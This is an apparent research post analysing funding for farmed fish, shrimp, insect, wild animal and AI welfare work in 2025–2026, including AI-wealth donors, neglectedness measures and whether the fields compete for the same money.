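By August 2026, new AI millionaires had given tens of millions of dollars that year to help factory-farmed animals, according to *The AI Windfall* (Bollard, 2026). Lewis Bollard runs Coefficient Giving's farm animal fund, so he is well placed to know, but he did not name the donors or recipients or divide the money by species. Even $20 million, the least that "tens of millions" could mean, would be almost three times the budget of the fish slaughter call, but chickens and pigs may have received most of the money.

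Bollard listed seven goals the movement could pursue with more money. One was to end the killing of farmed fish and shrimp without stunning, which he thought would spare over 100 billion animals a year. Others included getting rid of cages, ending the use of fast-growing chicken breeds and reviving the development of meat substitutes. He did not mention insects, but he did point to a little-known industry that raises 170 to 700 billion fish a year as live food for mandarin fish. The range is wide because nobody has counted these fish properly, but even the low figure is well above the 100 billion farmed fish in Coefficient Giving's estimate.

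The EA Animal Welfare Fund also prepared for growth in 2026, asking charities for plans to double their spending for several years without becoming much less effective. It expected most of the resulting grants to be between $250,000 and $2 million. The 11 grants that EA Funds reported for the second half of 2025 averaged about $86,000, so a typical new grant would be roughly three times as large or more. But the fund's first call under this plan was for cage-free campaigns, which help hens.

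#### Macroscopic Ventures and Longview

Two donors that support AI welfare were also growing quickly, although their totals don't show how much AI welfare received. Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million in 2026, more than three times its 2025 total. That money also has to cover work on AI misuse, cooperation between AI systems, democracy and animals, and no figure is available for AI welfare's share.

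Longview Philanthropy's total includes even more unrelated work. In its review of 2025, Longview reported directing over $50 million that year, and a staff member later raised the figure to over $60 million. A running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. If Longview kept up that pace, it would direct about $350 million in 2026. Most of its known work concerns catastrophic risks from AI and nuclear weapons. At the start of 2026 it employed four grantmakers for nuclear weapons alone, and in 2025 it had helped launch a $10 million nuclear consortium.

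#### The Anthropic listing

Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company plans to put another 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. It also matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. The cost of this giving had already appeared in the figures Anthropic showed to prospective investors (Weinberg, *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*).

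*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) predicts that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create the world's largest charitable organisations. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, predicted AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That prediction depended on both companies completing their listings. If farmed fish, invertebrates and digital minds together received 0.1% of this money, they would share about $40 million a year. Few of the new donors have said which causes they will choose, so there is no sound basis for predicting the actual share.

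Coefficient Giving expects to benefit as well. In July 2026, Berger said that it might grow a lot, though he did not expect it to dominate the new giving. Tuna and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic. Their spokesperson told *The New York Times* that they had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but did not identify the nonprofit. Open Philanthropy reopened funding for digital minds the same year, but no evidence connects the two decisions.

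#### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply in November and December 2026. It is not yet known whether donors have given less to animals or digital minds as a result. An effect may take months to appear, since many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price then will matter more than the price in December. If the shares were then worth a quarter less than at the listing, the founders' pledge would shrink from $112 billion to $84 billion, which is still far more than either field could use.

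Smaller charities face a more immediate risk if they hire people expecting gifts that never arrive. Bollard had warned in August that the new funding could disappear in a crash. He asked donors with no ties to AI to make longer commitments and suggested they not keep all their wealth in AI shares. The Animal Welfare Fund advised charities to prefer fixed-term contracts, pilots and other spending they could reduce later.

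A crash in AI company shares could reduce funding for AI welfare and animal welfare at the same time. Macroscopic Ventures gives to both and has invested in Anthropic, so its budget may depend on the same shares as the new individual donors' giving.

### More AI welfare groups, few published sums

The number of people and groups working on digital minds grew in early 2026. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* reported that Cameron Berg had founded Reciprocal Research to run experiments on AI consciousness, and that Lucius Caviola had started Cambridge Digital Minds to study how society should deal with digital minds. Eleos AI hired a chief scientist, and three research training programmes took on fellows or projects in the field. The newsletter did not give budgets for any of them.

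Rethink Priorities also published its Digital Consciousness Model, which scores AI systems on more than 200 indicators from 13 theories of consciousness. Current language models scored well above a 1960s chatbot and far below humans. These scores can help a funder decide which questions to study next, but they are only as reliable as the theories behind them, which disagree with one another.

Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize* offers a first prize of $20,000, one of the few public sums, for research on how AI systems treat one another. The deadline is 1 May 2027, so nobody has won it yet.

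The Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on neuroscience led by Doris Tsao, according to The Digital Minds Newsletter. Tsao's programme is basic research into how the brain produces conscious experience and intelligent behaviour, though its findings could one day help with judgments about shrimp or AI. Because Astera also runs the digital sentience work that The Navigation Fund handed over, the neuroscience money could easily be miscounted as AI welfare spending, and at $60 million a year it would far exceed every other figure in the field.

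### What invertebrate and wild animal groups still lack

Shrimp Welfare Project appealed to the public in late 2025, as its last Open Philanthropy grant was running out. The donation site FarmKind held a fundraiser from 25 November to 2 December, with about 25 blog posts in favour of giving to shrimp and a debate moderated by the philosopher Peter Singer. *Shrimp Welfare Project's 100B ambition* announced the fundraiser beforehand, and no figure for the amount raised is available. A week of giving is unlikely to replace a grant worth $1 million a year, though small donors can spread a charity's risk.

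Tookey expected Rethink Priorities to spend about $915,000 on invertebrates through the end of 2026. The money was available only for a limited time, and all of it came from donors who had restricted it to invertebrates. It was a little over half of what the animal team needed for the year to keep working at its 2025 level. The team planned to look for a more humane way to slaughter insects, support at least three new welfare projects in priority regions and give more money to smaller groups.

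The Navigation Fund's commitment to the insect work ends in December 2026, and whether it will renew is not known. Without a renewal, insect researchers would need a new main donor within weeks. The Arthropoda Foundation is so small that it could keep a few studies going at most. The new AI donors could easily afford to pay for insect research, but none has publicly promised to.

Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, told donors in late 2025 that the animal team could use $2.185 million more by the end of 2026, which was 1.4 times its 2025 spending. The team responsible for digital minds asked for $2 million, or 2.4 times its spending, but its request also covered other work. The largest item was $825,000 for comparing causes with one another, and a project on the policy and social implications of conscious AI would cost $130,000. Both requests included money for reserves.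 The animal team's request also included $100,000 to train about five new researchers on invertebrates and wild animals, where Davis thought a shortage of skilled people was holding back progress.

#### Nobody scheduled to improve the comparisons

A reader of Davis's appeal asked whether Rethink Priorities planned to make its comparisons between species less uncertain. He noted that a book based on its research put the welfare range of a shrimp at 8 percent of a human's. He thought one millionth, the ratio of their neuron counts, was also a reasonable guess, though it is 80,000 times smaller. Yet he understood that some funders, when checking how robust a decision was, assumed the true value lay within a factor of ten of the published estimate.

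Tookey replied that the organisation had no work on this scheduled but might consider a project later in the year. Scoping one would cost about $2,000, which the reader offered to give himself. Rethink Priorities had already rejected using neuron counts alone as a measure. Donors were preparing to spend tens of millions of dollars on animals, but the best-known source of these comparisons had no budget to improve them.

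#### Wild animals

Katz and colleagues (2026), in *Five Wild Animal Welfare Organizations estimate $3-8M in room for additional funding*, asked groups working on wild animals how much more money they could use in 2027. The five that answered gave a combined range of $3.16 million to $8.23 million. The lower amount would strengthen their existing plans, and the higher amount would fund more ambitious ones. The groups could count only spending that current or probable funding would not cover and that would be at least 75 percent as effective as their best programme.

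Rethink Priorities, one of the five groups, supplied the method and checked that everyone had followed it, but did not audit the figures. The groups had an interest in showing that they could use more money, but the estimate also leaves out two groups that declined to take part, individual researchers, and organisations that do not exist yet. One reader put the field's current funding at about $5 million a year. If that is roughly right, the groups were asking for an increase of 60 to 165 percent, which is small compared with the sums expected from Anthropic.

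Katz and colleagues also considered whether wild animals should have a separate fund. General animal funds mostly attract donors who care about farmed animals, and could stop funding work on wild animals in any year. A separate fund would give interested donors an obvious place to give and could help small groups they had never heard of. But it would need staff and overheads in a field short of people and money. It might also lead other funders to assume wild animals no longer needed their help.

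Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that he expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy and thought midsize donors would be especially important. He had been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees. The Navigation Fund has guaranteed its support for his charity only to the end of 2026, and most of those employees' shares become available in spring 2027, so the charity may have to rely on its reserves for several months.

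### Known sums for 2025 and 2026

The table below counts each award in full when the funder made or reported it, and labels budgets and planned spending as such. It leaves out company spending, Astera's neuroscience programme and the 2024 NYU endowment. Some rows overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. The Animal Welfare Fund's $214,678 for Rethink Priorities' programme on neglected animals has no row because it is probably part of the $915,000 for invertebrates.

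AI welfare has the smallest known sum because its main funders do not publish their awards. Its true total is certainly much higher, since a single research fellow costs more than the $20,000 prize. The low figure for research across species may be more accurate, because the large research grants of earlier years came from Open Philanthropy, which published them. But Coefficient Giving's missing summaries could include a newer large grant.

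| Subject | Known sums | Sources | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | $650,000 over two years for Fish Welfare Initiative; about $7 million budgeted for capture and slaughter | Open Philanthropy; Coefficient Giving | Awards from the call; other grants from Coefficient Giving; gifts from AI donors |
| Shrimp and other crustaceans | $438,000 for the International Council for Animal Welfare, including $148,000 recommended to a partner; $137,000 over two years for Crustacean Compassion | EA Animal Welfare Fund; EA Funds | Shrimp Welfare Project's income; payments from The Navigation Fund; individual grants from the Aquatic Animal Funding Circle |
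| Insects | $85,198 in small grants; an unknown part of the $915,000 that Rethink Priorities planned to spend on all invertebrates | Animal Charity Evaluators; Davis | The Navigation Fund's insect grant; any funding for 2027 |
| Cross-species sentience research | No new award known; about $490,000 from the 2023 Queen Mary grant, if the university spent it evenly until mid-2026 | Open Philanthropy | Any successor to the Queen Mary grant; money for better welfare comparisons |
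| AI welfare | $20,000 first prize, not yet awarded | Cambridge Digital Minds | Awards from both Longview rounds; grants from Coefficient Giving and Macroscopic Ventures; Eleos AI's income |

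## How neglectedness was judged

Donors leave so many grants unpublished that nobody can compare the total funding for insect welfare and digital minds. So people who call either field neglected also count full-time workers, divide the money by the number of animals, compare a group's share of a budget with its share of the animals, or measure how fast a field is growing. These methods can give very different results, but they are all based on the assumption that an extra dollar or worker usually does more good in a field with little money or few workers.

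### The framework

Open Philanthropy devised a way of choosing causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, later turned it into a formula. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good done by an extra dollar into three ratios:

good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

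Importance is how much good comes from solving one percent of the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a one percent increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases the field's resources. For example, $10,000 adds 1 percent to a field with $1 million but 0.01 percent to a field with $100 million.

The terms cancel, so the equation is true whatever numbers go into it. It helps only if estimating the three parts separately is easier than directly estimating the good done by a dollar.

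80,000 Hours gives each part a score, and two extra points mean ten times as much good. A field with ten full-time staff or $1 million a year scores 10 for neglectedness, and one with 100 staff or $10 million scores 8. If staff and money give different scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lower one. It also assumes that every problem attracts at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise, because a group it has never heard of may be working on it.

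How neglected a problem looks also depends on how broadly it is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that a well-chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, tends to look better than a broad one, such as global health. Similarly, insects look more neglected than invertebrates as a whole, and digital minds look more neglected than AI safety.

### Dividing by the size of the field

A common shortcut is to divide a field's stakes and tractability by its current resources. This is correct if returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of resources solves the same fraction of the problem. Let *S* be the stakes (the good done by solving the whole problem), *T* the tractability and *R* the current resources. Then:

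total good done = *S* × *T* × ln(*R*) + a constant

A doubling of *R* always adds about 0.69 × *S* × *T*, however large the field already is. Differentiating with respect to *R* gives the value of one more unit:

value of an extra unit ≈ *S* × *T* ÷ *R*

If two fields have equal stakes and tractability, a new worker does twice as much good in the one that is half the size.

Cotton-Barratt argued in *Areas of endeavour* that each tenfold increase in effort often brings a research field roughly the same benefit. If a field had ten problems that took a month each, ten that took ten months each and ten that took 100 months each, solving the first group would take ten months of work, the second 100 and the third 1,000. The argument assumes that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest.

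Cotton-Barratt tested what happens if researchers work on every problem at once because they don't know which are easy. In a model with 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, doubling the total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of an extra unit by a factor of 1.4, compared with a factor of 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. But he warned that the logarithmic rule can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and insect welfare and digital minds are both near the beginning.

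Others object to giving neglectedness so much weight. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns do not guarantee that money does more good in a neglected field, and that diminishing returns may be less common than people assume. A small field can have diminishing returns and still be a poor choice if even its best projects achieve little. *Against neglectedness* makes a related complaint about the definitions 80,000 Hours uses. The shortcut allows for this objection through *T*, but only if someone estimates *T* for each field instead of assuming it is the same in both.

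### What each measure counts

#### Total dollars

Birnbaum (2026) guessed in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* that funding for digital minds was "probably in the low millions" of dollars, compared with a few hundred million for AI safety.

The best survey of animal spending comes from the Stray Dog Institute, a foundation that works on animals in the food system. *State of the Movement 2024* (Driscoll, 2025) added up the spending of 211 organisations that help animals farmed or caught for food. They had spent $259.6 million in their latest financial year, of which only $134,571 went specifically to farmed insects.

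That figure is probably too low for the whole field. The Arthropoda Foundation alone gave about $160,000 to seven insect studies in 2025, according to a comment under *To a first approximation, all farmed animals are bugs*. When Rethink Priorities introduced its donor guides on the EA Forum, it also warned that much of the important work on insects and shrimp is confidential, which makes these fields look less developed than they are.

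Another way to estimate total funding is to add up known grants. When Eevee (2024) asked readers *How much funding do invertebrate welfare organizations get?*, one replied with a list of grants from Open Philanthropy and EA Funds. The entries for Shrimp Welfare Project total $2.73 million for 2022 and 2023, but two are identical $45,000 grants from the same quarter, so one may be a duplicate. A list like this also leaves out private donors.

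Comparing total dollars also assumes that a dollar buys about as much in one field as in another. The seven insect studies cost about $23,000 each, less than half the lowest annual salary that Longview Philanthropy offered its research fellows in digital minds.

#### Full-time workers

Headcounts avoid the problem of unequal salaries, but they depend on who counts as working in the field. In *Understanding the Moral Status of Digital Minds*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, Fenwick wrote in 2024 that he knew of "maybe only a few dozen people" focused on the questions he thought most important. He noted that many academic fields study related issues.

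In January 2026 Birnbaum estimated that probably fewer than 50 people worked full time on digital minds. He had recently been among about 150 people at an Eleos AI conference on AI consciousness and welfare, but thought far fewer worked on the subject full time. Longview mentioned recent hires at AI companies and several new mentorship programmes in its 2026 call for proposals, so the number may have since passed 50.

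Birnbaum's figure for insects is much weaker. He wrote that "someone gave me a number of 10-15 full-timers" and that he did not know how accurate it was. He did not say who gave him the number or which organisations it covered, and no better count is available. The Insect Welfare Research Society relies largely on volunteers and has one full-time employee. This fits a very small field, but it also means a count of full-time staff misses much of the work.

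#### Dollars per animal

The table shows spending per farmed animal. It divides the spending in Driscoll's survey by Romero Waldhorn and Autric's estimates of the number of animals alive on farms at any moment.

| Animals | Spending | Alive on farms | Spending per million animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | $54.5 million | 33.1 billion | $1,645 |
| Fish | $3.9 million | 102.8 billion | $38 |
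| Shrimp | $1.8 million | 230 billion | $8 |
| Insects | $134,571 | 85 billion | $1.60 |

The shrimp row overstates the money for shrimp, because the survey's category also includes other crustaceans, bivalves (such as mussels) and snails. The table leaves out $100.2 million that charities reported for farmed land animals in general and $13.9 million for farmed aquatic animals in general, because it is unknown how much of this money helped each group.

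The results also depend on whether spending is divided by the number of animals alive at one time or the number that pass through farms in a year. Farms slaughter about 440 billion shrimp a year, so using the annual count roughly halves the spending per shrimp. The difference is larger for insects because their lives are much shorter. Effective Thesis' *Insect welfare in farmed, wild, and research contexts* puts the number farmed each year at over 1.2 trillion, which reduces the spending on insects from $1.60 per million to about 11 cents per million. The annual count suits work on slaughter, since every animal dies once. The number alive at one time is better for work on living conditions because it reflects how much time animals spend on farms.

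No such denominator exists for digital minds. If no AI system is sentient today, the present population is zero and the calculation is impossible. A funder could use a future population instead, but estimates vary enormously. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2025) suggested that hundreds of millions could exist by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Funding of $3 million, as an example of "low millions", for 300 million future minds comes to $10,000 per million, six times the figure for chickens. If there were a thousand times as many minds, it would fall to $10 per million, close to the figure for shrimp.

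Calculating spending per mind becomes useless when looking further ahead. Birnbaum cites estimates of 10^54 to 10^58 individuals in the far future, most of them digital, which would reduce the spending per mind to practically nothing. He also reports an expert survey whose median estimate was a 50 percent chance of someone creating a digital mind by 2050. He points out that many of those experts already work in the field, so they may take the idea more seriously than others would. People also disagree about whether to count a model, each running copy, or the character it plays as one mind.

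#### Share of a field's budget

In August 2025 Farmed Animal Funders told donors that aquatic animals receive 11 percent of global farmed-animal philanthropy. The network put the number slaughtered on farms each year at 100 billion fish and 440 billion shrimp. Birnbaum gives a figure of 90 to 100 billion for factory-farmed land animals (he calls them invertebrates, but the number fits vertebrates such as chickens and pigs). Aquatic animals would then make up about 85 percent of the animals killed on farms, excluding insects.

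Farmed Animal Funders did not give a source for the 11 percent, but it matches Driscoll's survey from four months earlier, in which charities spent $29.1 million of their $259.6 million on aquatic animals. If the number came from there, it measures what charities spent rather than what donors gave, and it includes $6.9 million for wild-caught animals. Farmed aquatic animals alone got about 9 percent, which is a better figure to compare with deaths on farms.

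Charities could not say which animals benefited from another 20 percent of the spending. Aquatic animals' share of the money would be 31 percent if all of that spending helped them, or 14 percent if it was divided in the same proportions as the rest. Both figures are well below their 85 percent share of the animals.

Adding 1.2 trillion insects reduces aquatic animals to about 29 percent of the total. Insects then make up about 65 percent, yet only 0.05 percent of the spending went specifically to them. Counting other uses of animals can shift the numbers even more. In Animal Ethics' *The exploitation of invertebrates in numbers*, invertebrates are about 19 of every 20 animals killed, and around 90 percent of the total comes from two uses, shrimp fishing and the production of carmine, a red dye made from insects.

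A donor who divided money by these shares would spend a lot on insects used to make dye, whether or not anyone knew how to help them. The method weights every animal equally, however small its welfare range, and leaves out the cost of helping it.

Budget shares are even less useful for comparing insects with AI systems, because the percentages refer to different budgets. On Birnbaum's rough figures, digital minds might receive about 1 percent as much as AI safety, which is twenty times the insects' 0.05 percent.

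The species figures may soon be out of date, since new survey results are due by the end of the year, according to Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2026*. In an earlier survey, Farmed Animal Funders called fish and invertebrates "much more neglected" than other farmed animals based on spending in 2020, but only about 120 charities gave a breakdown by animal.

#### Expected growth

A small field may grow quickly without a particular donor's help. Birnbaum thought that attention and funding for digital minds were rising, partly because the subject had, or would soon gain, more status. He didn't expect insect welfare to gain similar status. If digital minds grew to 100 workers while insect welfare stayed at 12, the ratio between them would rise from about four to one to more than eight to one.

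Both the problem and the workforce can grow. Effective Thesis expects farms to raise at least 8 trillion insects a year by 2030. With 12 workers, that would be about 670 billion insects per worker, up from 100 billion now. Birnbaum cites a less certain projection from Rethink Priorities, which ranges from 1.8 trillion to 17.3 trillion by 2033.

A field's growth can strengthen or weaken the case for funding it now. If many researchers are about to enter digital minds, someone who starts today may only finish a project slightly sooner than a later arrival would have. Birnbaum adds that advanced AI might eventually do the research better and faster. But early workers may influence rules that are hard to change later. He cites the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's suggestion that factory farming may have lasted because it became established before people had thought seriously about its morality.

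### A worked comparison

Suppose that 50 people work full time on digital minds and 12 on insects. By the shortcut, an extra worker adds equal value in both fields when:

*S* × *T* for digital minds ÷ 50 = *S* × *T* for insects ÷ 12

The next worker would therefore do equal good in either field if the stakes of digital minds multiplied by their tractability were 50 ÷ 12, or about 4.2, times the same product for insects. If the ratio is higher, the next worker should go to digital minds, and if it is lower, to insects. Counting the effect of adding a whole person to such small fields lowers the threshold to about 4.0, the ratio of ln(13/12) to ln(51/50), but this hardly matters when the headcounts are so uncertain.

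The next table shows the required ratio for other headcounts. The figure of 150 for digital minds is certainly too high because it includes everyone at the Eleos conference as a full-time worker. The figure of 30 for insects is based on the assumption that counting confidential and part-time work would at least double the published estimate.

| Digital minds workers | 10 on insects | 12 on insects | 15 on insects | 30 on insects |
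|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 150 | 15.0 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

If 30 to 50 people work on digital minds and 10 to 15 on insects, digital minds has between 2 and 5 times as many people. More extreme assumptions widen that range to between 1 and 15 times. Digital minds is at least as crowded as insect welfare under all of these assumptions, but it is tiny compared with AI safety, where Birnbaum thought a few thousand researchers worked full time.

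Comparing money instead of workers gives a similar range. If work on digital minds receives $3 million, that is 22 times the $134,571 for insects in Driscoll's survey and 3 times the $1 million that 80,000 Hours would assume for insects by default.

Mistakes in the headcounts matter much less than mistakes about the stakes. A better count might double or halve the ratio, but Shiller's estimate of the number of digital minds could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. So two people could agree on every headcount in the table and still disagree about where the next worker should go.

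### Where the method fails

#### Very small fields

Returns may rise at first, because a field's early workers need colleagues, journals and employers before they can achieve much. If the good done grows with the square of the number of workers, an extra worker does more good in a larger field. With equal stakes and tractability, a new worker would then do 4.2 times as much good in digital minds as in insects. If returns are logarithmic, the worker would instead do 4.2 times as much good in insects as in digital minds.

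80,000 Hours accepts that returns might rise in very small fields. The first people to study a problem also find out whether anyone can solve it, which makes their work especially valuable. Rethink Priorities thinks that small sums can pay for tests of new approaches and create momentum for work on insects and shrimp. But it says that many of the main producing countries need new organisations, and people to found them, before advocacy can begin. Extra money may achieve little there until someone is ready to use it.

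#### Research in neighbouring fields

Neuroscientists who study consciousness may contribute to work on digital minds without intending to. When 80,000 Hours judges how neglected a problem is, it normally counts only people who are directly trying to solve it. It accounts for everyone else's work when it judges tractability, since a new worker will solve less if others have already tried the promising approaches. Its example is ageing, where it thinks general biomedical research has probably produced most of the progress.

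Counting these neighbouring fields could change the comparison a lot. Suppose that general research on consciousness is worth 50 full-time workers to each field. Digital minds would then have 100 workers and insects 62, and the required ratio would fall from 4.2 to 1.6. If the research helped only digital minds, the ratio would rise to 8.3. Nobody has published an estimate of how much it helps either field, so a funder has to choose one of these treatments and use it for both neglectedness and tractability.

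#### Fields that are small for good reasons

Donors may avoid a field because they have looked at it and found little to do. 80,000 Hours therefore treats neglectedness as a good sign only when others have overlooked a problem for bad reasons, such as not valuing those who would benefit. Insects could be neglected partly for this reason, since many people don't care about them. But Birnbaum thought it was too early to know which measures for insects would work.

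Birnbaum was more doubtful about digital minds after the Eleos conference. He still thought the stakes could be enormous, but suspected that people had fewer effective ways to influence the outcome than he had believed, partly because nobody can reliably tell whether an AI system is conscious. Chicken welfare has many more workers and much more money, but he could cite a 2019 Rethink Priorities estimate that each dollar spent on corporate campaigns affected 9 to 120 years of chicken life. Money may do more good in a large field with results like that than in a small one where nobody yet knows what to do.

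### What the funders relied on

Open Philanthropy had long said that, other things being equal, it preferred causes "that receive less attention from others". However, neither the 2024 withdrawal from invertebrates nor the 2025 reopening of digital minds came with an argument about neglectedness. Moskovitz's remark in 2024 that digital minds did not yet need much money was about how much the field could use, and even an extremely neglected field may have no good use for a large sum.

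Longview Philanthropy came closest to quantifying neglectedness when it wrote that research on AI sentience should be at least ten times larger. This implies an ideal size for the research, which the headcounts do not provide. A funder should keep adding money until the next dollar would do no more good there than elsewhere. If returns are logarithmic and the ideal size is ten times the present one, an extra dollar now does ten times as much good in this research as in the funder's next best option. Longview did not say what that option was.

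Longview required fellowship and grant applicants to explain what they would do without the money, which is a more direct test of neglectedness. The answers could show whether a grant would add a worker to the field or pay someone who was going to work on digital minds anyway. For career development fellowships, Longview gave priority to people who could not easily do the work otherwise.

Farmed Animal Funders used the 11 percent figure to show donors that aquatic animals were neglected. Its funding circle received proposals from 18 organisations besides the ten it supported. The network thought that the ten it recommended could each use about $100,000 more, and that larger groups could use more than that. Charities therefore wanted more money than the circle gave them, but the network, unlike Longview, did not say how large the field should be.

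## Whether the two fields compete for the same money

A grant for AI welfare costs animals something only if the donor would otherwise have given them some of the money. If the donor would have spent it on AI safety instead, AI safety bears the cost. In general:

money animals lose = AI welfare grant × share that would otherwise have gone to animals

No funder publishes that share. The best available evidence is what donors have said about their budgets and what else they pay for.

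### Evidence for separate budgets

When Good Ventures announced in June 2024 that it was withdrawing from some subjects, a reader of the EA Forum feared that it was taking money from animals to spend more on AI. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied in a forum comment, "No, the farm animal welfare budget is not changing." He added that any money freed within farm animal welfare would go to other farm animal work, and that some of the subjects Good Ventures was leaving or declining to enter were in AI.

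If Open Philanthropy kept to this plan, the money withdrawn from shrimp and insects went to animals such as chickens and fish, not to AI work. Likewise, declining to fund digital minds would have freed no money for animals. Open Philanthropy published no budget that would let outsiders check this, and Berger was not speaking about later years, when Good Ventures reopened digital minds to funding.

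His reply fits how Open Philanthropy already worked. In 2023 Emily Oehlsen, who then led its grantmaking on global health and wellbeing, explained that farm animal grants and grants for people each had their own "bar", a minimum amount of good per dollar. Open Philanthropy tried to spend well within each area and divided money between areas using something like worldview diversification, which means funding several moral outlooks that might be right instead of only the one that scores highest.

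Oehlsen was answering a critic who thought animal grants did about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as grants for people. Open Philanthropy's own estimates put the two within a factor of ten of each other, a difference she considered well within the margin of error. An organisation with a single budget would still have had to decide how to respond to a possible tenfold difference, but Open Philanthropy could postpone that decision because its budgets were separate.

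Separate budgets can still change over time. Oehlsen said that if Open Philanthropy became confident that it should equalise returns across areas, and found large differences, it would probably adjust the split after giving its staff plenty of notice. That had not happened by the time of the renaming. Berger wrote afterwards that he still found worldview diversification attractive, partly because he did not think funders should take estimates of expected value literally. Tuna and Moskovitz plan to give their fortune away in their lifetimes, so over decades any money they spend on AI will be unavailable for animals, even if no programme's budget falls this year.

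Money from other donors is often harder to move. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that these donors provided about 15 percent of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and that their dollars were "not fungible". For instance, the Lead Exposure Action Fund had raised $104 million to fight lead poisoning, and none of that can go to shrimp or digital minds. But a new donor's gift to one programme might let Good Ventures give that programme less and spend the difference elsewhere. Berger acknowledged this risk and said Open Philanthropy had no clear principles for handling it beyond being open with donors. Open Philanthropy's public database generally left out other donors' grants, so outsiders could not use it to look for such shifts.

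#### AI safety as the likely alternative

Longview Philanthropy's AI team handles its digital minds work. Longview says donors who give more than $100,000 can choose among three private funds, which cover advanced AI, digital sentience and nuclear weapons policy. None is for animals. A commenter who doubted the digital sentience fund recommended the advanced AI fund instead. The digital sentience fund's manager replied that he also gave some weight to preventing an AI takeover. Neither compared the digital sentience fund with animal charities.

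A donor who comes to Longview is therefore more likely to be choosing between AI welfare and AI safety than between AI welfare and shrimp welfare. The donor may have first chosen Longview over an animal fund, but no published record covers that choice.

Digital minds probably also compete mainly with AI safety for Good Ventures' money, because Open Philanthropy's AI programme had handled the two Montréal grants and was the obvious candidate to handle new ones. But research that covers every kind of being can draw on animal funding. The moral weight grant came from the farm animal programme, so the money would probably otherwise have gone to a grant for chickens or fish, even though the results might one day help funders think about AI.

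### Money that could go to either field

The Sentience Institute is the clearest case of resources moving from animals to AI, though a small one. By late 2023, its remaining projects on factory farming depended on earmarked gifts, so an unrestricted gift would have supported animal research in 2018 but mostly AI research in 2023.

Rethink Priorities could face a similar choice on a larger scale. Davis told donors that $1 million in unrestricted money could pay for research that foundations rarely fund, such as better estimates of the global burden of disease, new ways to help shrimp, or studies of digital minds. If the organisation split the money equally among those three subjects, each would get about $333,000. If it then dropped digital minds and divided that share equally between the other two, shrimp research would gain about $167,000, or 50 cents for each dollar no longer spent on digital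 minds.

That figure depends entirely on the assumed split. It would be zero for gifts from the donors who preferred that Rethink Priorities not spend their unrestricted money on invertebrates.

At Rethink Priorities, the team that studies digital minds may press harder for flexible money than the animal team, because its reserves would run out sooner. In September 2025 the animal team held $1,405,000, enough for about ten and a half months at its 2025 rate of spending. The digital minds team held $445,000, enough for about six and a half months. That team also compares causes, so a gift to it would not necessarily pay for AI research. Donors who would rather make the trade-off themselves than leave it to the organisation can give to either team directly.

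#### The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures

The Navigation Fund paid for both fields in 2025, and its staff could have spent some of their Digital Sentience Consortium money on insects. Since the digital sentience work moved to the Astera Institute, the two fields no longer compete for money within a single foundation's annual plan. Jed McCaleb could still give more to one organisation and less to the other. It is not known whether any money moved with the work.

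Macroscopic Ventures funds both fields. Its Idealist profile groups AI welfare with AI governance, policy and cooperative AI (research on helping AI systems avoid conflict with one another and with people), and lists animal welfare separately. Its largest publicly known commitments went to cooperative AI. Granted AI lists $15 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, but gives no amounts for Eleos AI or Rethink Priorities. If Macroscopic gave less to AI welfare, the money would be at least as likely to go to cooperative AI as to animals, but this is a guess from a partial list of grants. Macroscopic has not said how it divides its budget.

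Money is also hard to classify when one institution receives it for both purposes. The donors who endowed the centre at New York University (NYU) did not have to choose between animals and AI, but the centre's staff now decide each year how to spend the income.

### Competition for people and attention

Even if every budget were separate, the fields could compete for the same people. Jeff Sebo, for example, co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* and convened a workshop on Rethink Priorities' model of AI consciousness. He also leads NYU's Wild Animal Welfare program with Becca Franks. In July 2024, Open Philanthropy gave that program a final $200,000, which it called an "exit grant", according to Longterm Wiki's *New York University*. Sebo's work on AI could take time from his work on wild animals, whoever funds it. But no public record shows that his animal work has shrunk, and some of his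 work may serve both subjects.

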